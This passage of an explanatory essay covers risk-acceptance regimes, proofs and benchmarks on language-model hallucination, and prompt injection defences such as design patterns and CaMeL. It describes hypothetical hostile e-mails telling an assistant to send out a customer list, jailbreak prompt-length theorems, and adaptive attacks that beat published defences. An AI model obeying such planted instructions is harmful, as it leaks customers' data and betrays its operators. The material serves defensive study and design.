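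The FDA had already barred Red No. 3 from cosmetics in 1990 because of the rat studies, but it left the dye in food for another 35 years. So even an absolute ban depends on whether an agency is willing to apply it and whether the public is willing to give up the product. In 1977 the FDA proposed banning saccharin, which had caused bladder tumours in rats. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead.

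A rule like this works best when a regulator can ban one product and people can easily switch to another, as they can with dyes. It would work badly for general faults in language models. If a single false statement were enough to disqualify a model, every model would be disqualified, and the developers who tested hardest would lose theirs first. Banning one use of a model would be more workable, because the regulator would not have to show that the model never fails.

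### European medical devices: risk against benefit

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 allows a device to carry risks that are acceptable when weighed against its benefits to the patient. A pacemaker, for example, can injure or kill a patient, but a patient who needs one may also die without it. Manufacturers must reduce risks "as far as possible", which the regulation defines as reducing them as much as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. A manufacturer would not have to thicken a pacemaker's wire to make it less likely to break if the thicker wire caused more harm by damaging veins during surgery than it prevented by breaking less often.

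This differs from ALARP because the manufacturer's costs are not supposed to count. When European standards bodies adopted the 2012 version of ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, they warned that the EU directives then in force did not allow manufacturers to use ALARP to stop reducing a risk for economic reasons. In practice, cost still has some influence because the regulation's benchmark for devices is the "state of the art", which depends partly on what companies have found worth developing.

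Weighing risk against benefit allows much larger risks than HSE's limits would. A heart implant with a 1 in 100 chance of killing the patient may be a good choice for someone who would probably die without it. The same risk would be unacceptable in a product with no medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses. The regulation holds such products to a stricter standard because they have no medical benefit to weigh against the risk.

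ISO 14971 leaves the manufacturer's own management to set the criteria for acceptable risk. When a risk exceeds those criteria and further reduction is impracticable, the manufacturer may still sell the device if it can show that the medical benefits outweigh the risk. For most devices outside the lowest risk class, an independent certification body must review the manufacturer's case before the device goes on sale.

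This gives companies more discretion than they have in many other industries. Behrens and Özcan compare nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, and find that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk while companies have to show that they meet it. American nuclear operators, for example, must show that the risk of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 a year. A fixed number like this would not suit medical devices well, because the risk worth taking depends on how ill the patient is. But a company that sets its own criteria has an incentive to make them lenient.

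The benefit and the risk of a medical device usually fall on the same person, who can discuss both with a doctor. With the retailer's e-mail assistant, they fall on different people, and saving the retailer money on wages is a poor reason for its customers to risk a leak. The EU AI Act nevertheless borrows the idea of acceptable residual risk for its high-risk systems.

### When nobody knows the probability

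The ALARP calculation needs an estimate of how likely a harm is, and sometimes no reliable estimate exists. HSE then relies less on probability and more on consequences. If there is good reason to think that serious harm might occur, regulators construct credible scenarios and plan for them. At the extreme, they assume that the harmful event will happen. For example, they may treat a suspected carcinogen as though exposure to it will cause cancer, and demand very strict controls.

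ISO 14971 similarly requires medical device makers to decide in advance how they will judge risks whose probability they cannot estimate. When manufacturers classify medical software by the harm it could do, a companion standard, IEC 62304, requires them to assume that it will fail. The makers of the Therac-25, by contrast, left programming errors out of their safety analysis.

The Delaney Clause removes the need to estimate the probability of harm, but only once someone has found that an additive causes cancer, so it does not cover untested carcinogens. A separate part of the law partly fills this gap for new additives by requiring the manufacturer to show that an additive is safe before the FDA approves it.

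The retailer could use HSE's approach for its assistant. The retailer does not know how often strangers will try to steal the customer list, or how often they will succeed. But if it assumed that one of them would get the model to comply, it could still see that limits on the file tool and outgoing mail were worthwhile.

HSE notes that planning for the worst case can systematically overestimate risks, alarm the public and lead to spending out of proportion to the benefit. Such planning also gives little guidance when the worst case has no limit. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity in a conventional risk assessment would appear to be infinite.

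HSE distinguishes both of these problems from ignorance, in which the people assessing a system have not thought of the hazard at all. To reduce this ignorance, HSE recommends involving people from many disciplines and publishing the reasoning early enough for outsiders to challenge it.

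## Can a language model be stopped from stating falsehoods?

The retailer's assistant might tell a customer that she has 60 days to return a coat when the limit is 30. Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

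Some researchers have proved that hallucination is inevitable, and others deny it. Both sides are right about the models they define. They differ mainly on whether a model has to answer every question.

### A proof that every model errs somewhere

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a computable function, a procedure that takes any text and returns text after a finite number of steps. They assume every question has exactly one correct answer, given by another computable function called the "ground truth". A model hallucinates if it ever gives a different answer.

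Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose we make a numbered list of models, with each stage of a model's training as a separate entry, and a numbered list of all possible questions. We then define the truth so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. With three models and yes-or-no questions, it might look like this:

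| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question. More training doesn't help, because the list already includes every later stage of training. If answers can be any text, we can also choose the true answer to question n so that it differs from the answers of the first n models. Model 5 is then wrong about question 5 and every question after it, so each model errs infinitely often. The argument works for a list of one, so it covers any single model, however its developers built it. This means no model can be guaranteed to catch all its own errors, even by checking its reasoning before it answers.

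The inference from this proof to the real world is weak. The proof shows that every model gets some possible truth wrong, but it does this by constructing a truth that contradicts the models. A retailer's returns policy is a page of text that wasn't constructed this way, so it doesn't follow that a model will get it wrong.

Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies in practice because real tasks include hard computations, such as listing every string of a given length that uses only two letters. There are 2^50 such strings of 50 letters, more than a million billion, so no existing model could finish the list. But few customers ask for such a list, and a model could decline to produce it. Inventing a returns policy is an error on a problem that a model is able to compute, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not account for such errors.

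The proof also gives no error rate. A model that erred only on questions more than a million words long would err on infinitely many questions, but the retailer would never notice. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, argue for this reason that the theorem cannot explain the failures people meet in practice. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, concludes from the theorem that developers should aim to reduce and manage hallucinations rather than eliminate them. That may be the right aim, but the theorem is a poor reason for it, because the errors it guarantees might never occur in use and so might not need managing.

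### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a rate, but only for calibrated models and a narrower class of facts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, when a calibrated model gives a group of statements a certain probability, those statements appear in real text about that often on average. Pre-training pushes models towards calibration because it rewards them for matching the probabilities of real text.

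Some facts are arbitrary, meaning no rule lets anyone work them out. Understanding numbers is enough to tell that 572 is less than 120,523, but nobody can deduce who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday.

Suppose that half of the lunch reports in the training data describe a lunch that appears nowhere else. We can then estimate, using a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing, that about half of all future lunch reports will describe lunches missing from the data. A fact that appears only once was nearly missed, so the number of such facts indicates how many others the sample missed. A calibrated model must therefore give about half of its probability to lunches that aren't in the data. It has no way to distinguish the ones that happened from the vastly larger number that didn't, so nearly all of that half goes to falsehoods.

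The simplest version of the result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. With a million lunch reports, the last term is less than one percentage point, and the term before it is negligible because there are so many possible false lunches. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore hallucinate in at least 49% of the lunch reports it wrote.

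Kalai and Vempala assume error-free training data, at most one fact per document, no prompts, and no unseen fact that is much likelier than the others. They expect errors to be more common under realistic conditions. But they find no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, or to invent the titles of books and articles, which usually appear many times in the training data. They also say their result does not show that hallucination is inevitable, because post-training can reduce it by making the model less calibrated.

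"Truth" also has a special meaning in this framework. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the subject, points out that a fact here is any statement that the source of the training data could contain. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that is missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, and a false one that appears there does not.

### Why writing is harder than checking

Kalai and colleagues extend this result to other kinds of error, to models that respond to prompts, and to training data that includes "I don't know". They start with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. In their imaginary test, half of the statements are valid and come from the same source as the training data, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E|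 is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. They prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model writes errors, and the misclassification rate is how often it gets the test wrong. |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how much of the model's own output lies above the threshold with how much of real text does.

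The factor of two comes from the two ways of failing the test. First, a model may reject valid statements because it gives them a probability below the threshold, 1/|E|. Suppose these statements make up 10% of real text. If the model is calibrated, statements below the threshold will also make up about 10% of its output. Nearly all of that output will be errors, because valid statements are scarce and each one below the threshold has only a tiny probability. Second, the model may accept errors because it gives them a probability above the threshold. If it accepts 10% of all possible errors, it must produce them at least 10% of the time. Together, these two groups make up about 20% of the model's output, but each kind of mistake affects only half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 10%.

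For birthdays, the |V|/|E| term lowers the estimate by only about half a percentage point, because each person has two acceptable responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million training examples, the full theorem guarantees a minimum of about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can get close to this minimum, so the true minimum is not much higher.

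### Letting the model decline

These results apply to base models, which have been pre-trained but not post-trained. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. As a counterexample, they describe a program that never hallucinates. It does sums with a calculator, looks up answers to the questions in its database, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The program is also very poor at predicting ordinary text, so it is not calibrated and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

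This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, who formally define a hallucination as any response, including "I don't know", other than the one correct answer. But when they discuss practical consequences, they treat refusals separately and grant that a model that never answers never hallucinates. The two claims are compatible if refusals don't count as falsehoods. A model that answers new questions of every kind will be wrong about some possible truth, but it need not be wrong if it gives only answers someone has checked.

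A model that always says "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it is useless. The retailer would be paying for software that passes every e-mail to a clerk. So the retailer has to decide how many refusals it will accept to avoid one error.

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers currently get this trade-off wrong because of how they test models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can gain a point but cannot lose one, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to train a model that guesses. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit. The peer-reviewed version of this work is Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

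Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Correct answers still earn one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but that is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds.) If a model is 80% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. At exactly 75%, answering and declining have the same expected score.

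The retailer could choose its threshold in the same way. Suppose a correct automatic answer saves 2 euros of a clerk's time, and a wrong one costs 18 euros in refunds and apologies. A wrong answer then costs nine times as much as a correct one saves, which is the penalty for t = 0.9, so the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical for a general test to reflect real harms, because these vary between uses and users, but a company with a single use can estimate them.

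This rule limits errors without eliminating them. Even a model that judged its confidence perfectly would be wrong on one in ten of the answers it gave with 90% confidence. The rule also depends on the model's confidence being accurate, and Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can adjust their answers to a stated threshold.

### How often current models are wrong

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a test of short factual questions, in which graders mark each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate*, which has the same title as the 2025 paper, compares two models from that year on this test. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. The older model ranks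 higher on accuracy alone, although it was wrong nearly three times as often. If each correct answer earned 1 point and each error lost 3, the newer model would score −56 per 100 questions and the older one −201. Both would score higher by declining every question, which would earn zero.

A more recent independent test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, was released in October 2026 and measures factual recall in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The original version had 6,000 questions, and the new one drops those that had become too easy. A model gains a point for each correct answer, loses one for each wrong answer, and loses nothing for declining to answer. The final score ranges from −100 to 100.

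Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46, although it has the highest accuracy of any model, at 68%. The published figures don't include every rate for both models, but the missing ones follow from the definitions. The table also adds what each model would score under other penalties:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 | Always "I don't know" |
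|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | about 59% | 68% | 0% |
| Wrong answers | about 5% | about 22% | 0% |
| Score with no penalty | about 59 | 68 | 0 |
| Score with a 1-point penalty | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| Score with a 3-point penalty | about 45 | about 2 | 0 |

Gemini 4 Carbon declined or only partly answered more than a third of the questions, compared with about a tenth for Claude Fable 5.1. A researcher who checks every answer may prefer the model that finds more answers, but the retailer, which sends answers straight to customers, would probably prefer the one that makes fewer errors.

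Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly, instead of declining, among all those it did not get right. A model can therefore achieve a low rate by declining most questions. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but it is not among the top three on the overall score, so it cannot have answered more than about half of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* reports that the lowest rate on the older version was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

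Scores have risen quickly. Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of the first 40 models scored above zero. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. In spring 2026 the top score was 33, and GPT-6 Astra later scored 44 on the same version of the test.

Models with more knowledge did not always make fewer errors. In the spring, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 the highest accuracy, at 57%, but an overall score of 20. Because that score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, the model must have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* noted that it declined to answer less often than its peers.

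These rates come from deliberately difficult questions, so the retailer can't use them to estimate how often its assistant will misstate a delivery date. It would have to check a sample of its own mail. But the results show that developers can greatly reduce false statements, and that part of the reduction comes from models declining to answer more often.

### Looking the answer up

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem does not apply here, because the model has information about the truth beyond its training examples. They do not claim that retrieval eliminates errors in practice, and they leave open how well it works at scale.

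Kalai and Vempala also argue that there is no statistical reason why mistakes in tasks such as summarising a document must reach a reader. If someone can check a summary against the document, they can discard any summary that contains a mistake. This depends on a check that works. Models sometimes add details that are not in a document even when instructed to use nothing else.

Searching also fails when the answer isn't in the documents, and a model trained to guess may then guess. Some errors don't come from missing information, so searching doesn't help with them. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. Models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, which makes counting letters awkward. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem step by step before answering, spelled the word out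 and got the right answer, 1.

For returns, the retailer can go further by having the model choose from a list of approved paragraphs instead of writing the policy in its own words. Ordinary code would then paste the chosen paragraph into the reply, so the assistant could no longer invent a policy, however often the model hallucinates. It could still choose the paragraph about sale items for a customer who paid full price, and an approved paragraph could be out of date. A customer whose coat arrived damaged would also get a less helpful reply if no paragraph covered that.

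Longer pieces of work are harder to restrict in this way, so someone has to check them. Artificial Analysis and the legal technology company Harvey now do this in a test based on 120 legal tasks. They compare each piece of work with its source documents and give it no credit if it contains a single material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This gives developers a reason to make models check their sources.

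### Air Canada: from a wrong answer to a loss

Error rates measure reliability, but whether a false statement does harm depends on what people do with it. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes how a customer lost money by relying on one false answer from the airline's website.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Its answer linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for about $1,630 and applied for the reduction within a week. After months of e-mails, the airline still refused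 to pay, though an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that the customer, Moffatt, had reasonably relied on it and would not otherwise have flown at the last minute. It awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The lawyer Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools that companies had programmed in advance.

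Xu and colleagues cite this dispute as a financial loss caused by a language model. The decision does not establish that the chatbot was a language model, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. It may have been an older program with a badly written answer, and the result for Moffatt would have been the same.

The false answer became costly when Moffatt relied on it to buy a ticket. The link to the correct rule did not prevent this because, like a warning label, it worked only if the customer read it. The tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada could have kept the error from reaching Moffatt by having the chatbot display the text of the bereavement page. Even after the booking, it could have prevented most of the loss by honouring the chatbot's offer, at a cost of about $650.

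Some companies' errors are harder to repair. If a hospital's chatbot told a patient the wrong dose of a medicine and the patient was injured, the hospital could pay compensation but might be unable to reverse the injury. The hospital would need to set a much higher confidence threshold than an airline would, or have a pharmacist check each answer. It might reasonably decide not to let the chatbot answer questions about doses at all.

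## Can hostile instructions be kept from working?

Databases used to have a weakness much like prompt injection, and programmers found a reliable fix. A shop's website might take whatever a visitor typed into its search box and paste it into a database command. If the visitor typed part of a command instead of a product name, the database would carry it out, and the visitor could copy every customer record. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language used for database commands. Parameterised queries prevent it by putting the visitor's text in a fixed slot, where the database doesn't treat it as a command.

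The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that language models have no such cure. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explains that a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. The retailer's instructions and the customer's e-mail reach the model as one sequence of tokens. A developer can label the e-mail as data, train the model to favour the developer's instructions, or screen incoming mail for attacks. These measures make an attack harder, but they try to add a distinction that the model does not make. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nothing will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

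### A deputy that is easy to confuse

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if it has special powers and can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually fix this by making the program check who is asking. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because nobody can fix it this way.

He advises developers to assume that an attacker could use any tool the model can call, and to limit the damage this could do. He also advises them to watch for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice. He fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them.

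"Inherently" may be too strong. People also receive both instructions and information through language, and a competent clerk doesn't hand over the money in the till just because she reads a letter instructing her to. A model might likewise learn to recognize, almost every time, which instructions to follow. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) predicts that a maximally intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a human employee.

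Nobody can yet guarantee that a model won't fall for hostile instructions, the way clerks sometimes fall for fraud. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements showing that current models do not reliably separate instructions from data, and that neither careful prompting nor further training fixes this. It also reports that attackers who adapted to twelve published defences of this kind defeated most of them more than 90% of the time.

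OpenAI, which sells a browser that can act for its user, has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully "solved" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). According to The Decoder, the company called firm guarantees "challenging" but was optimistic that finding attacks early and responding quickly could greatly reduce the risk.

### Does every set of guardrails have a hole?

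In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) claims to prove that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that decide which requests a model may answer. Vassilev is mainly concerned with jailbreaking, in which users word their own requests so that the model breaks its developer's rules, but a filter for planted instructions faces much the same difficulty.

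He assumes that a prompt can be any string of text. There are then infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words. He treats the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts only statements whose proofs it can verify.

His proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It uses the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is more than n bits long", where n is a large number. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

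Now suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. We could then write a program that searches through prompts and proofs until it finds a verified case, then outputs that prompt. This program would be short, because the only part that grows with n is n itself, and even a million takes only 20 bits to write down. So a short program would output a prompt that, according to the checker, no short program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

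Vassilev's argument does not support his conclusion that some hostile prompts will evade any policy. The checker cannot verify how long a program must be to output a given prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without that information. He defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy classifies as unacceptable and blocks. The same statements about program length would be unprovable even for a filter that blocked every prompt.

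The conclusion may still be true of any useful filter, and Vassilev also gives a less formal but more convincing argument. Language is ambiguous, and a filter often has to infer a person's purpose. His example is "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could be a question about history or cryptography, or a request for help with a crime. The words alone do not always show which, so a filter that relies only on them will either allow some requests from criminals or block some from students.

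In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves a precise version of this trade-off for an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that reads each one before it runs. No gatekeeper working from checkable evidence can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever stop. One program in the paper looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. Mathematicians have never found such a number or proved that none exists, so nobody can currently certify that the program is safe.

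A gatekeeper can avoid approving anything unsafe by approving only programs that come with a proof of safety. It will then reject some safe programs, which makes it less useful, just as a model is less useful when it answers "I don't know". Pérez-Acle adds that the theorem gives no probability of harm, and his simulations suggest that randomly chosen programs rarely cause the problem.

### Behaviours that are rare but possible

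Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a result about the model itself rather than a filter. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. Training can make the badly behaved component's share, α, very small. The theorem assumes that α is still above zero, that the badly behaved component behaves badly after any prompt, and that the two components write noticeably different text.

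The proof treats a prompt as evidence about which component is writing. Suppose the bad component starts with a share of one in a billion, and each sentence of a prompt is 1,000 times likelier to come from the bad component than from the good one. Each sentence then multiplies the odds in favour of the bad component by 1,000. After three sentences the odds are about even, and after four they are about 1,000 to 1. In general, there is a prompt that brings the model's average behaviour to within ε of the bad component's, or makes it even worse, and its length in sentences is

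(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) ÷ β

β measures how strongly each sentence separates the two components. In the example, β is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9. For ε = 0.01, the formula gives just under four sentences.

The length of the prompt an attacker needs depends on the logarithm of α, so extra training helps surprisingly little. If a developer made the bad component another thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only one more sentence. Generating 1,000 answers and keeping the best-behaved one would also add just one sentence. Standing instructions to behave well help more, because the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to the length of those instructions.

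Wolf and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama 2, Meta's openly available model. They couldn't extract a bad component from the model, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used that instead. Their estimates implied that about three sentences would be enough, close to what they observed.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the model has a consistently bad component. The paper's abstract says that a prompt can bring out any behaviour that has some probability of occurring, but the theorem also requires this component. A model that wrote one offensive sentence in a billion at random, regardless of the prompt, would have a non-zero probability of the behaviour, but no prompt could make it more likely. Real models do respond to context, so the assumption is reasonable for many behaviours, but developers would have to test it for each one. The theorem also doesn't apply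 if training has removed the bad component completely.

### Making attacks too expensive

Even if a prompt that breaks the safeguards always exists, an attacker still has to find it. Vassilev's proof includes no method for finding such prompts and no estimate of how rare they are. Wolf and colleagues give a length for such a prompt, and it is worryingly short, but an attacker without a good model of the bad component may need many attempts to find one.

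Vassilev therefore aims for a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources", as he puts it in NIST's summary of his work. He recommends that companies employ people to look for hostile prompts before attackers find them, keep updating the guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

Suppose each attempt to trick the retailer's assistant costs a fraudster 1 euro of his time, and one in 200 works. Each success then costs him 200 euros on average, so he loses money if the retailer caps refunds at 50 euros. But the same safeguards would not protect a customer list that he could sell for 5,000 euros. So the retailer can discourage him by reducing what he stands to gain, as well as by making the model harder to trick.

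This calculation changes if he can reuse what he finds. If the same message works at 99 other retailers, he will spend about 300 euros in all and collect 5,000. Vassilev notes that once hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it elsewhere soon afterwards. Frequent updates help because they shorten the useful life of each discovery. Cost does less to deter a government's hackers, or someone who wants to do damage and doesn't care about profit.

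### Putting the limits outside the model

These proofs don't apply to limits that ordinary software enforces on what a model can do. If a model's file tool can open only one customer's order, no prompt will get the whole customer list out of it.

OpenAI now recommends thinking about AI agents in this way. It compares them to customer service staff. Dishonest customers will sometimes fool the staff, so employers use computer systems to limit the refunds staff can give. ChatGPT has a similar check on outgoing information. If the system detects that the model is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, it either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

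Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, turn this into a general principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they describe six designs for agents with narrower jobs:

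| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger an action on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model decides which tools to use before it reads any untrusted text | Change the contents of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | Separate models without tools each read one document and return something simple, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
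| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another, without tools, reads the untrusted text | Corrupt the text that the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then processes the untrusted text | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query |

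Suppose an assistant has to find this month's invoices and e-mail them to the accounts department. If one model reads every file and sends the e-mail, instructions in a hostile file could make it send confidential documents to a stranger. The map-reduce design limits the damage by having a separate model read each file and answer only "invoice" or "not an invoice". Hostile instructions can then at most get their own file counted as an invoice, which an attacker could also do by writing a fake invoice.

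### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is the best-known system of this kind. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published it in 2025. It combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute designs, and tracks where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a manager at the retailer asks an assistant to send a customer, Ms Okafor, the delivery date in the courier's latest e-mail.

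1. A "privileged" model reads the manager's request, which the system trusts, and writes a short program. The program fetches the courier's e-mail, extracts the date, looks up Ms Okafor's address in the customer database and sends her the date. This model never sees the e-mail.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and operates the tools.
3. When the program needs the date, the interpreter gives the e-mail to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools. It stores the answer without showing it to the privileged model.
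4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and the people allowed to read it.
5. Before using a tool, the interpreter checks these labels against the company's security policies. For example, a policy might forbid sending a customer's data to anyone else.

Suppose the courier's e-mail contains a hidden instruction to send out the customer list. The quarantined model may follow it, but the model can only return an answer. The program has no step that opens the list, and nothing in the e-mail can add one. Researchers call this property control-flow integrity.

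The labels protect against a different attack. If the manager had asked the assistant to send the date to the address given in the e-mail, an attacker could have put their own address there without changing the program. A policy can block this because the label shows that the address came from an untrusted source.

The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and personal tasks. According to *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker tasks in four environments. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and that none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It also used almost three times as many tokens, making it more expensive to run.

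A loss of seven percentage points is modest for a guarantee, but the guarantee has limits. CaMeL does not try to stop hostile text from producing a misleading answer, so Ms Okafor could still receive a false delivery date. Its designers also showed that private information could leak through indirect signs, such as whether a program stops with an error. The manager might paste hostile text into her own request, which the system trusts. Someone also has to write good policies, and if the system instead asks the manager to approve every doubtful action, she may start approving them without reading.

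### What later work has added

Some companies now connect several agents, so that one agent gives jobs to others. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that such a system can be insecure even if every agent in it uses CaMeL. When one agent includes text from an outside source in a request, the next agent trusts the whole request. They propose sending instructions and outside data through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The agents completed fewer tasks with separate channels, but the loss was modest for the strongest models, which suggests that it may shrink as models improve.

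Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are harder to protect because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model writes a plan in advance, with a branch for each situation it expects. Hostile text on the screen can't add steps to the plan, but it may still mislead the agent into taking the wrong branch, so the plan needs further protection.

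Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the agent's plan before the agent acts. If a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, their software can reject a plan that leaves out the approval. The check is conservative, so it may also reject some safe plans.

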